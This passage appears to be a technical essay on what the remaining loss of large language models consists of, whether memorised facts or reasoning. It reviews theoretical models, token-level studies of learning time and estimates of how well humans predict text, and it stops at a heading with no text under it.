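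The general argument doesn't require discrete quanta, only that text has structure at every level of detail and that finer distinctions matter less often but are more numerous. For example, under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the words ranked 101 to 1,000 make up about as much text as those ranked 11 to 100, although there are ten times as many of them. A model that has learned the common words still has nearly as much to gain from learning the rarer ones.

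A long record of biased coin tosses looks irregular, but a predictor can learn only the bias, because the rest is noise. By contrast, larger models seem to keep getting better at predicting language because it describes a world far more complex than any of them. On this view, the tail consists of increasingly rare structure of every kind, such as an uncommon surname, an obscure genre or an unusual step in a proof. How much of it is reasoning depends on how much reasoning people write down and how often that reasoning determines the next word.

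### When the tail consists of facts

Marcus Hutter proposed an earlier theory in 2021, which Michaud and colleagues consider arguably the closest to their own. In Hutter's theory, a model learns a feature as soon as the feature appears once in the training data. If the features have Zipfian frequencies, the expected loss falls as a power law, though the actual loss varies widely from one training set to another.

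The information theorist Łukasz Dębowski has studied an idealised language, the Santa Fe process, in which the only features to learn are facts. Every statement has the form "fact number k has the value z". For each statement, k is drawn afresh at random, with power-law frequencies. The value z is 0 or 1 and is set once for each fact by a coin toss, so all statements about the same fact agree. The choice of k is noise, which a reader can predict only from how common each fact is. The value carries 1 bit of information the first time a reader meets the fact and none after that.

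After D statements, the reducible loss on the values is the chance that the next statement concerns a fact that has not come up before:

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D, which falls roughly as D^−α/(α+1)

This is the same exponent as in the quantization model. A fact that comes up on average once in a million statements has a 37 per cent chance of not having appeared after a million statements, and a 0.7 per cent chance after five million. Because the language has infinitely many facts, there are always new ones to learn.

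Each value in this language is set by an independent coin toss, so a reader can't work it out from the others. The last bits of loss therefore always encode facts that have to be memorized, and a larger model would store more of them without being more intelligent.

Real facts are less independent than those in the Santa Fe process. Someone who knows when a woman's children were born can guess roughly when she was born, and someone who knows a town's region can guess what language its street names are in. A model that makes such inferences has fewer bits to memorise, so inference can reduce some of the loss on facts. But the exact birth year usually has to be memorised, and the more arbitrary facts a corpus contains, the closer it comes to the Santa Fe process.

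### When the tail consists of structure

*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies the other extreme, artificial languages with almost nothing to memorise. Each text is generated by a tree. A single symbol at the top passes a randomly altered version of itself to each of its d children. The children do the same, and after h levels the d^h symbols in the bottom row form the text. The symbols above that row are hidden and stand for things like topic and grammar. The same short rule applies at every level, so a model has few facts to store. To predict the next token well, it has to infer the hidden symbols from the tokens it has seen.

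In one of these languages, the symbols are colours on a hidden tree, and each child takes a random colour different from its parent's. A text is valid if some colouring of the tree could have produced it. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that if each symbol has enough children relative to the number of colours, a model that sees only a limited stretch of recent text almost always writes invalid text. They compare this failure to code in which each function compiles but the program does not.

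This failure would add very little to the loss. Suppose a model sees only the previous block of 256 tokens, in a language with three colours and four children per symbol, as in one of their experiments. If the model knows its position in the tree, the only information the earlier text could give it about the next 256 tokens is the colour of one hidden symbol. That is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is about 0.006 bits per token. For a language like this, the idea that the last bits are the deepest is close to literally true, since a tiny excess loss can be the difference between coherent and incoherent text.

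The paper also shows that a model without reasoning needs a context that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model that can reason by writing notes to itself needs a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the length, and it can then sample from the language exactly. For instance, it could note its position and the hidden symbols directly above the current token. When the tree grows from 6 levels to 12, the text grows from 4,096 tokens to 16.8 million. The notes only double in length, while the context needed without them grows about 4,000-fold. Gaitonde and colleagues trained transformers (the usual type of language model) on these languages, and the models behaved much as the theory predicted, with and without notes.

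These theorems concern context length and the quality of generated text, not how loss changes with model size or data. A simple calculation shows how such structure could produce a scaling curve. Distant tokens are only faintly related, so a model needs more text to detect the structure that links them. Suppose each further level of structure takes eight times as much text to learn and halves the reducible loss. After m levels, the model has trained on 8^m times as much text and 2^(−m) of the original reducible loss remains, so reducible loss falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of training text.

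Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues have developed theories of scaling based on hierarchical languages. In 2025, they gave the rules of such a language power-law frequencies. For next-token prediction, those frequencies affected the details of the learning curve, but the hierarchy determined its overall exponent. Frequency of use, which is central to the quantization model, therefore does not necessarily determine how quickly a model learns.

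If a few rules generated all of language, the last bits would be about coherence over longer and longer stretches, such as keeping a dead character dead or making the parts of a program fit together. Gwern described lapses of this kind. But that assumption is as extreme as the assumption that facts are all independent, because a real novel contains both a plot and arbitrary details such as street names.

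### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) gave a different argument for expecting reasoning to improve with lower loss. In their framework, as Michaud and colleagues summarise it, predicting a piece of text requires combining several skills, such as understanding irony and doing arithmetic. Arora and Goyal conclude that as loss falls, competence at combinations of skills improves about as fast as competence at single skills.

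Suppose a model fails to understand 10 per cent of short passages. It fails a task that joins two random passages if it misunderstands either one, so it fails at most 20 per cent of such tasks. If scaling halves its failure rate on single passages to 5 per cent, it fails at most 10 per cent of the pairs, which is at least as well as it once did on single passages. For the model to do as well on combinations of four, its failure rate on single passages has to fall to a quarter of the original, or 2.5 per cent.

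A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four. No corpus could contain enough examples of every group of four for a model to learn each one separately, so a model that is competent at most of them must be combining skills in ways it has not seen. That would be a form of generalisation, and it would come from lower loss alone.

The argument depends on Arora and Goyal's assumption that a model's excess loss on text closely tracks its errors on questions that test whether it has understood the text. If a fall in loss came entirely from newly learned facts, the model would understand text no better, and its competence at combining skills would not improve. The assumption rules this case out, so it presupposes much of what is in dispute about the last bits of loss.

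A second assumption is that skills mix roughly at random in text, which would make most combinations about equally rare. But writers don't choose skills at random, and the combinations that matter for a new scientific problem are likely to be among those they have seldom used. If 99 per cent of passages use familiar combinations, a model can fail on every unfamiliar one and still have an error rate of 1 per cent, which could not happen under random mixing. The theory gives good reason to expect better understanding to spread to combinations, but it can't show that falling loss brings better understanding.

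### How low the loss would have to go

One theoretical result holds whatever the remaining loss consists of. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much text a judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's. Their method, known as the Direct Approach, assumes that a model must be competent if nobody can tell its output from that of competent people. A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from people, just as a program can play superb chess in a recognisably inhuman style. The loss needed for indistinguishability therefore gives an upper bound on the difficulty of reaching human-level performance, which a model might achieve at a higher loss.

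The mathematics is that of a sequential test, in which a judge collects evidence until it is strong enough. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q. The judge starts with even odds and reads a text that a person wrote. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by p/q, and so adds ln(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds. The average of ln(p/q) over human text is the divergence of q from p, which is the reducible loss, d nats per token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the logarithm has to reach ln 100, or 4.6, so the judge needs about

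4.6/d tokens

(For text the model wrote, the rate depends on the divergence in the other direction, which the loss doesn't measure.) As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out, halving the reducible loss doubles the time a model can last in such a test.

People are worse judges than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a "slowdown" factor. Estimates they collected from staff at Epoch, the research institute that published the paper, put the factor between about 10 and 290. The table uses 50 as an illustration.

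| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 230,000 |

The first row is close to Chinchilla's reducible loss under the published constants. At that loss, an ideal judge would recognise human text within a sentence or so, and the slower judge within two or three pages. At 0.001 nats, the ideal judge would need several thousand tokens, about the length of a short scientific paper. By the Chinchilla formula, reaching that loss would take about 2 × 10^39 arithmetic operations, or about 3 million billion times Chinchilla's training compute. Few people would treat an extrapolation that long as a forecast, but a slower judge would need as many tokens at a much higher loss, which would take far less compute to reach.

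The derivation doesn't depend on what kind of errors a model makes. Suppose two models each lose 5 nats on one token in twenty and nothing elsewhere, so that d is 0.25 for both, but one model's errors are all missing facts and the other's are all failed steps of reasoning. An ideal judge needs the same amount of text in both cases. If failures of reasoning instead add only 0.00001 nats per token to the loss, a model can still make all of them until its reducible loss is nearly that low, but an ideal judge would need about 460,000 tokens to notice them.

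The content does matter for human judges. A reader will probably notice that a dead character has spoken, but probably not that a surname is slightly too common for the region. A model whose loss comes from lapses in reasoning would therefore be easier to detect than one with the same loss from misjudged names. Barnett and Besiroglu assume a single slowdown factor. They propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it, which would also test whether the factor is the same for different kinds of text.

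*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) reports that even small models predict text better than people do. A common objection, based on a puzzle Gwern raised about GPT-2, is that it therefore seems odd to look for human ability further down the same curve. Barnett replies that the method has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. People's role in it is to write the text and judge the model's imitation. A novelist can write a convincing page without being able to guess the next word of someone else's, but a model that matches the distribution of such pages has to predict far better than any reader.

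The reply is right about the method, but other difficulties remain. The formula treats the fitted floor E as the entropy of text. If the true entropy is 0.05 nats lower, every model on that curve has a real reducible loss of at least 0.05 nats, and an ideal judge will always succeed within about 92 tokens. The derivation also assumes that language is statistically uniform over long stretches, which Barnett and Besiroglu admit is an approximation. A model that matches web text has matched the competence people show on the web, which may be weak evidence that it can do original research.

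### Different tails, the same curve

In the quantization model, labeling a quantum a fact or a skill doesn't change the loss, since the formula contains only frequencies and the bits saved per use. The Santa Fe process and the tree languages also show that loss can fall at the same rate whether a model is learning facts or levels of structure. With α = 0.5, the reducible loss of the Santa Fe process falls as D^−1/3, as it does in the hierarchical example where each level takes eight times as much text. A thousand times as much text therefore reduces it to a tenth in both cases, after the model has learned about a hundred times as many facts in the Santa Fe process or three more levels of structure in the hierarchical example.

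A mixture is just as hard to recognise. Suppose the reducible loss consists of 0.20 nats from facts, which fall as D^−0.3, and 0.02 nats from reasoning, which fall as D^−0.1. Over a thousandfold increase in data, the exponent of the total falls only from 0.28 to 0.24, and uncertainty about the floor could easily hide that change. Reasoning would make up 9 per cent of the reducible loss at the start and 28 per cent at the end, and it would overtake facts only after a 100,000-fold increase. If the two exponents were swapped, reasoning's share would shrink towards zero. In theory, then, the last bits could become mostly reasoning or mostly trivia, and a smooth loss curve is not evidence for either.

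## Which tokens improve with training and model size

A smooth loss curve can't show whether a model is learning facts or methods of inference, so several groups of researchers have measured the loss on each token separately. They run many versions of a model on the same held-out text and record each token's surprisal under each version. The versions may be checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive stages of training) or finished models of different sizes. When the average loss falls between versions, the researchers can see which tokens had lower loss.

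### A learning time for every token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such records to explain why the average loss falls as a power law. They found that a typical token's loss stays level for a while, drops within a fairly short stretch of training and then levels off again, rather than following a power law of its own. The loss on the same token dropped at about the same stage in three training runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend more on the token and its context than on chance.

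To date the drop, they fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the loss on each token:

ℓ(a) = ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the point reached in training (or the amount of data, or the size of the model). ℓ_post is the lower plateau and Δ is the size of the drop. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop, and λ sets how sudden the drop is. For example, a token whose loss falls from 5 nats to 1, with a learning time of 100 billion training tokens and a λ of 0.1 per billion, has a loss of 4.5 nats at 80 billion tokens, 3 at 100 billion and 1.5 at 120 billion. About three quarters of the drop therefore happens between 80 and 120 billion tokens.

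The rate at which this curve falls is a pulse, close to zero except around the learning time. Averaging the pulses of all tokens gives the rate at which the total loss falls. When Wang and colleagues aligned the pulses by learning time, the average shape was almost the same for tokens learned early and tokens learned late. They then replaced every pulse with one standard pulse and kept only each token's learning time. They call the distribution of these times the learning-time spectrum. Together, the spectrum and the standard pulse closely reproduced the measured rate at which the total loss fell.

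Some of this agreement is automatic, since curves that fit every token must also add up to the total. But a standard pulse works nearly as well as the individual ones, which means that the shape of the total curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage. In the invented example below, the loss on a token drops by 0.8 nats when the model learns it, and with each doubling of the training text the model learns four fifths as many additional tokens as it did with the previous doubling.

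| Training text (billions of tokens) | Newly learned tokens per 1,000 | Fall in mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 100 | 0.080 |
| 20 to 40 | 80 | 0.064 |
| 40 to 80 | 64 | 0.051 |

If this pattern continues indefinitely, each doubling leaves 80 per cent of the reducible loss. The reducible loss then follows a power law with an exponent of 0.32, although the loss on any single token does not. The quantization model is similar, but with quanta instead of tokens.

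The experiments varied one thing at a time:

| What varied | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

The experiments included more than 110 runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, reasoning, books, papers and code. No model with 6 billion parameters was trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla, so a fully trained model of that size would probably have learned many of the tokens that count as late here. In a further check on models with only 19 million parameters, the reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8 per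 cent of the variation in the rate of decline under four combinations of corpus and tokenizer.

Other measurements cast doubt on the idea that a token's loss falls in a single step. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* describes an experiment on OLMo-2, a language model trained on several different amounts of text. The loss curves of individual tokens were noisy and had no obvious common form, and power laws fitted a substantial share of them well. A sigmoid fitted to a gradual decline still has a midpoint, so tokens can still be ranked by learning time even where there is no step. Learning times are less useful when a token improves in stages. After "Marie Curie was born in the year", a model might first learn to expect a year, then one in the nineteenth century, and only much later 1867. A single learning time would not distinguish the last stage, which requires a stored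 fact, from the earlier ones.

### What comes late

Wang and colleagues compared average learning times within three groupings of held-out tokens.

- **Kind of text.** Tokens from books, papers and general web pages come first. Mathematics and knowledge-oriented text are in the middle, and reasoning, question-answering and code come later, with code last of all.
- **Frequency.** The rarer a token is in the corpus, the later the model learns it on average.
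- **Context.** For each token, they found the shortest stretch of preceding text that gives 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full context. Tokens that need a longer stretch come later, and the trend continues beyond 256 tokens.

They don't say which of the three scales these averages refer to. Because the averages describe what a model learns early and late in training, they most likely refer to the training steps of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The argument for scaling is partly about larger models, and a token that one model learns late in training isn't necessarily one that only large models learn.

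These results fit both sides of the dispute. Models are later to learn text that sets out reasoning than text that sets out knowledge, and later to learn tokens that depend on distant context than tokens that depend on the last few words. Both follow from Gwern's argument. But models also learn rare tokens late, as they would if the last bits of loss came from surnames, technical terms and place names.

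The three groupings also overlap. A variable name in a computer program may be a rare token, in a specialised kind of text, that repeats a name defined 400 tokens earlier. It would count as late material in all three groupings, yet predicting it may require only copying. Predicting whom a detective will accuse also requires a long context, but the reader has to work out who is guilty.

A document's label is a poor guide to how much reasoning its individual tokens require. Scientific papers contain some of the most demanding written reasoning, yet their tokens are learned early on average, presumably because most of them belong to ordinary prose. A worked solution also contains many tokens that require no inference, such as "therefore" or a number copied from the line above.

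A difference between domains can even arise when reasoning has no effect at all. In this invented example, a model learns common tokens after 20 billion tokens of training and rare ones after 100 billion, whatever the text is about:

| Kind of text | Share of common tokens | Share of rare tokens | Average learning time (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 90% | 10% | 28 |
| Reasoning | 60% | 40% | 52 |

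The reasoning text appears much harder only because it has more rare tokens. The balance of the corpus also affects the order in which models learn tokens, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why models learn Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones.

The size of the drops, unlike their timing, varies little with the kind of text. The median drop is 0.792 for English knowledge text, 0.806 for reasoning text, 0.815 for general web pages and 0.855 for code. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit, a typical drop multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3. A token could therefore count as learned when its probability rises only from 10 to 23 per cent.

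So the median drop in loss when the model learns a token is about the same for reasoning text as for knowledge text. The total drop could still differ, because a median ignores the size of the largest drops. If the loss on three tokens falls by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 nats, and the loss on three others falls by 0.7, 0.8 and 6 nats, both groups have a median drop of 0.8 nats, but the total drop is about four times as large in the second group.

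Text that a model learns late on average may still account for only a small share of the remaining loss if it makes up little of the corpus. Code may be an example of the difference between learning time and remaining loss. It comes last in the ordering by learning time, but Chinchilla's loss per byte was lower on code than on any other kind of text that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

Learning times also describe only loss that a model has already removed. A token that the model never learns during the run has no learning time, and such tokens account for part of the reducible loss left at the end. To study last bits this way, a researcher has to choose an earlier point in training, say after 100 billion of the 300 billion tokens, and treat the later drops in loss as the last bits for the model at that point.

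### A test that would separate rarity from reasoning

Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens. Combined with the identity, context and source of each token, these would allow a direct test:

1. Sort the tokens into cells by frequency, by the length of context they need and by kind of text.
2. Take a random sample from each cell and have readers label every token as noise, copying, stored fact or inference.
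3. Compare the learning times of facts and inferences within the same cell.
4. For each label, add up the drops that come after a chosen date, weighting each cell by its size.

If models learn inferences later than facts that are equally rare and need equally long context, then difficulty alone delays learning. The sums in the fourth step would give the share of the late reduction in loss that comes from inference. Repeating them at successively later points in training would show whether that share grows, as the claim about the last bits requires. Labelling the tokens would be the hardest part, because many need both a fact and an inference. For example, predicting the year of Marie Curie's fortieth birthday requires knowing her birth year and adding forty. Labellers might also mistake a widely copied argument, which a model can recite, for one it has to work out.

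Wang and colleagues controlled difficulty directly in an artificial task. They trained small transformers on expressions built from additions, subtractions and multiplications, all computed modulo 23. The expressions came in ten lengths, each making up a tenth of the training examples, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. The models learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last.

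Here all lengths are equally frequent and expressions that need fewer steps are learned first, whereas the artificial task by Michaud and colleagues had equally difficult subtasks that were learned in order of frequency. Tokens can therefore be learned late just because they need more steps of calculation, as Gwern's argument assumes. Some of the effect may instead come from a model memorising the shortest expressions, which have few possible forms.

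A second version of the task made long expressions rarer, with the number of examples falling roughly as the square of the length. Across the 5,955 test expressions that the model learned under both mixtures, the orders in which it learned them had a correlation of 0.87. Long expressions were also the rare ones in the second mixture, so this doesn't show that difficulty outweighs rarity. A mixture in which long expressions are the most common would test one against the other.

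Changing the training examples partway through a run can make a model learn sooner. Three quarters of the way through, Wang and colleagues moved 10 percentage points of the sampling from expressions the model had learned long before to those it was about to learn. The model then reached the target loss 5.6 times as fast. Putting wrong answers on expressions it hadn't learned by the end of the original run hardly changed its progress over the next 10,000 steps, so at that stage those expressions were no more useful to it than noise.

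If ordinary text behaves the same way, a model learns little from passages that need inference far beyond its current ability until it has learned simpler steps. This resembles Gwern's early worry that the signal from logical reasoning might be too faint to learn from. But the experiment suggests that developers can help by supplying more text at the right level. The gains on real text were much smaller. Favouring documents with many tokens that a 290-million-parameter model was about to learn made its validation loss fall about 11 per cent faster.

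### Earlier measurements across model sizes

In an early comparison from 2020, Kaplan and colleagues grouped tokens by their position in a context of 1,024 tokens. Larger models had a lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no preceding text to use. Their loss also fell more quickly over the first few tokens. The benefit of size therefore extends beyond inferences over long stretches of text to predictions from short contexts, where knowing more facts or set phrases would help.

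In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed 102,350 individual tokens from Project Gutenberg books through the training of six of Meta's OPT models. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and all six trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from a chosen checkpoint onwards. They classed the token as improving if the line sloped clearly down, worsening if it sloped clearly up, and stagnating if the perplexity began and ended within 5 per cent of its average. About 60 per cent of tokens fell into one of these classes, and the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

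The share of stagnating tokens grew during training. Most were prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the later parts of words. If the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on a token after the first tenth of training, the larger models had too. But smaller models were still improving on many tokens where the 175-billion-parameter model had stopped. Xia and colleagues regard stagnating tokens as already learned, but their criterion measures only change, so an unpredictable phone number whose loss stays high would also count as stagnating.

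When a small model got worse at predicting a token, larger models often got worse at it too and then improved again. Xia and colleagues found no pattern in the parts of speech or positions of these tokens.

When they plotted the loss on a group of tokens against a model's overall perplexity instead of its training time, the curves for different model sizes largely coincided. With a few exceptions, a small model late in training and a large model early in training make similar predictions if their overall perplexity is the same. This makes it more likely that the orderings by Wang and colleagues hold for model size as well as for training steps. But the OPT models share a corpus, a tokenizer and much of their training procedure, so the result may not extend to models that differ in these ways.

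Xia and colleagues also asked what kind of text small models prefer. They took the next-token probabilities of a 125-million-parameter model, subtracted those of a 30-billion-parameter model, discarded negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that", and the two models give these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Small model | Large model | Difference | Rescaled |
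|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| bad | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| any other | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Text generated in this way was grammatical but made little sense. One example began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great" and went on to describe someone who woke up to find that she was still asleep. Early in training, every model assigned increasing probability to such text. The larger models later began to assign it less, but the smallest did not.

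This is some of the best early evidence about the content of what larger models learn. After grammar, they learned what sentences are likely to mean. A model has to connect the end of the sentence with "Fortunately" at the start to rule out "great". But this is a very short step, and a model might manage it because it has often seen "wasn't all that bad" after words of relief. Xia and colleagues conclude only that scale mainly brings kinds of knowledge other than linguistic skill.

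Some of the gain from scale involves neither meaning nor facts. When Xia and colleagues replaced 20 to 100 per cent of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones, larger models still had a lower perplexity, even when every token was random. The next token of fully random text cannot be predicted, but a model has a lower loss if it detects from the context that the text is random and stops predicting ordinary words. Larger models seem to adjust to the context better.

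### Where the loss is concentrated

A few badly predicted tokens contribute far more to a model's average loss than the many it predicts well. One token with a loss of 8 bits adds as much to the total as 80 tokens at 0.1 bits. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting their vocabulary tables. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and became more common as the models grew. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which the models had given probabilities between 1/32 and 1/1,024.

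The concentration fits nostalgebraist's point that a given increase in a token's probability lowers surprisal most where the model's prediction is worst. But some of these tokens are noise, and a single model's loss isn't enough to identify them.

Comparing two models gives a better idea of where loss can fall. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained from random parameters of the standard size with models trained from smaller starting values. The smaller values led to a lower loss. The paper ranks tokens by the two models' average loss and divides them into ten equal groups. The gain was greatest on tokens of moderate to high difficulty and smaller on the hardest, which were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict.

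The paper describes the tokens in between as requiring reasoning and the use of context. If greater scale has the same effect, the remaining gains are mostly on tokens that are difficult but not impossible to predict. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two models were the same size and had the same amount of training text. A token's difficulty also doesn't show whether predicting it requires a stored fact or an inference.

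In a 2024 experiment, Zhenghao Lin and colleagues trained an existing language model on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and compared each token's loss before and after. Loss stayed low on 51 per cent of tokens, fell from high to low on 26 per cent, stayed high on 11 per cent and rose on 12 per cent. The tokens whose loss fell therefore accounted for most of the visible learning. Those whose loss stayed high may be noise, or predicting them may require facts or inference that the model had not acquired.

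Lin and colleagues then trained a model only on tokens that looked worth learning. They used a second model, trained on the kind of text they wanted to match, to score every token, and counted only the higher-scoring tokens towards the loss. Accuracy on nine mathematical tasks rose by up to 30 percentage points. This supports the claim that a one-bit reduction in loss matters more on some tokens than on others. It also suggests that the average loss over all tokens is a poor guide to a model's mathematical ability. But the useful tokens in a mathematical corpus include notation, definitions and standard results as well as steps of reasoning, and the selection did not distinguish between them.

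Michaud and colleagues tried to identify skills without labelling tokens by hand. They calculated how the parameters of a Pythia model would have to change to improve its prediction of each token, and grouped tokens that called for similar changes, reasoning that these probably depend on the same mechanism. Many of the groups corresponded to a coherent behaviour. Group sizes fell roughly as a power law that matched the scaling exponent, a result they call tentative. Grouping by mechanism comes closer to content than grouping by frequency or source, but someone still has to decide whether each behaviour is a fact, a formatting habit or a step of reasoning. The size of a group also indicates how often a model uses a mechanism, not how much reducible loss remains there.

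### Splitting the loss by rank

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divide the loss in another way, using the position of the right token in the model's ranking of all possible tokens. The error is 0 if the right token comes first, 1 if it comes second, and so on. Let p_e be the share of predictions with error e, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the right token in those predictions. Write C for the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e for Q_e/C, so that the q_e add up to 1. The loss is then exactly

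loss = H(p_e) + KL(p_e‖q_e) − log C

The three terms are error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence. Error-entropy is the uncertainty about where the correct token will be in the ranking. Self-alignment measures how far the model's probabilities are out of proportion to how often the token at each rank is correct. The confidence term is smaller when the model gives higher probabilities to correct tokens overall.

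Suppose a model makes ten predictions. In eight, it ranks the right token first, with a mean probability of 0.6. In the other two, it ranks the right token second, with a mean probability of 0.2. Then p_e is 0.8 for rank one and 0.2 for rank two, C is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and q_e is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for rank one and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for rank two.

| Part of the loss | Bits per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
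| Error-entropy | 0.722 | 68% |
| Self-alignment | 0.010 | 1% |
| Confidence | 0.322 | 31% |
| Total | 1.054 | 100% |

Yan and colleagues calculated the three parts for 32 models, spanning five orders of magnitude in size, on text from Wikipedia, C4 and GitHub. Error-entropy fell roughly as a power law with model size, while the other two parts showed no consistent trend across the whole set. In small models, error-entropy made up about 80 to 90 per cent of the loss, and its share declined as models grew. On this account, the total loss departs from a power law in large models because the parts that do not shrink make up a growing share of it.

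The evidence that only error-entropy scales is weaker than this suggests. Across all 32 models, a power law explains 86, 90 and 72 per cent of the variation in error-entropy on the three kinds of text, only slightly more than the 84, 87 and 67 per cent it explains for the ordinary loss. Within the Qwen family, a power law also fits self-alignment fairly well, explaining 85 to 95 per cent of its variation. The slowdown also has a simpler explanation, because a loss that approaches the entropy of text must depart from a pure power law however its parts scale.

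The decomposition shows that scaling improves the order in which models rank tokens, as well as the probabilities they assign to them. But it does not distinguish errors of recall from errors of reasoning. Suppose one model ranks 1868 first and 1867 second as Marie Curie's year of birth, and another ranks "nine" first and "eight" second as the number of eggs Ana has left. If they give the right tokens the same probability, all three parts of the loss are identical. Error-entropy does not separate reducible loss from noise either. When a story depends on a fair coin toss, even a perfect predictor ranks the right outcome first only half the time, which leaves 1 bit of error-entropy on that token. In principle, error-entropy would be zero even for a model that always ranked the right token fifth, because the rank would be perfectly predictable.

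## How models and human readers differ in predicting text

People reason far better than small language models but have read far less text. If reasoning accounts for most of the loss, people should predict text better than small models. Human-level prediction was also the target in the argument for scaling, on the assumption that a model that predicts as well as a person must understand about as much. But it is hard to measure how well people predict, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

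### Guessing and betting

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess a passage letter by letter, trying each letter until they got it right. The alphabet was 26 letters and a space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser got 79 right on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight. Most mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways. For his main estimate, Shannon used samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

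A record of guesses doesn't show how confident the guesser was, so it gives only a range for the entropy. If q_i is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds at the ith attempt, and H is the entropy in bits per letter, then

Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Suppose the first guess at each letter is right 80 per cent of the time and the second is right the rest of the time. Two different guessers could produce this same record. One is 80 per cent sure of every letter, which gives the upper bound of 0.72 bits per letter. The other is certain of 60 per cent of the letters and considers two candidates equally likely for each of the rest, which gives the lower bound of 0.40 bits. Shannon's data gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

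Shannon's figures are bounds on the entropy of English, not measurements of human loss. A person would have a loss of 0.6 bits only by correctly narrowing every choice to a set of equally likely letters. Shannon also warned of considerable sampling error because he had only 100 guesses for each length of context. A later online repetition of the experiment, with 172,954 guesses, put the entropy at about 1.22 bits and suggested that small samples can make the estimate too low.

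Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. A player divides all their capital among the 27 symbols, and the right symbol pays 27 times the stake on it. Someone who puts a quarter of their money on the right letter ends the round with 6.75 times as much as before. If the player starts with 1 unit and has S_n after n letters,

loss = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n

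Because the stakes act as probabilities, betting measures a person's loss directly. The text was again *Jefferson the Virginian*. The players' combined bets gave a loss of 1.25 bits per letter, a figure that Debowski (2018) attributes to "committee gambling". Individual players had higher losses of about 1.3 to 1.7 bits per letter.

Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, narrowed Shannon's range by having a compression program play the guessing game. The program's guesses at a Thomas Hardy novel gave bounds of 1.42 and 2.45 bits. Its actual loss was 2.06 bits, 62.5 per cent of the way from the lower bound to the upper. If human confidence varies in a similar way, Shannon's human guesser had a loss of about 1.04 bits. Mahoney also notes that people misjudge probabilities when they bet, which makes their loss in the gambling game higher than their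 knowledge of English warrants.

### Where the figure of 0.7 comes from

Gwern compared GPT-3's loss with a human loss of 0.7 bits per character. A reader who looked for the source of this number found only a list of earlier estimates, including Shannon's range, and thought the uncertainty was large enough that GPT-3 might already have surpassed people. Gwern replied that he had rounded to 0.7 himself, starting from Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 and a theoretical estimate of 0.8. He leaned towards the low end because he thought studies of human prediction underestimate people, since their volunteers get little training and their texts contain few riddles or complicated chains of cause and effect. A figure of 0.6 would not have surprised him.

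Both starting points are estimates of the entropy of the text, not measurements of how well people predict it. The betting experiment does measure how well people predict, and its result is nearly twice 0.7. People's lack of training is a fair reason to think they could do better than 1.25, but it doesn't indicate how much better. People might well beat models on a corpus of riddles, but the dispute is about the loss on ordinary writing, where riddles are rare.

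### People against small models

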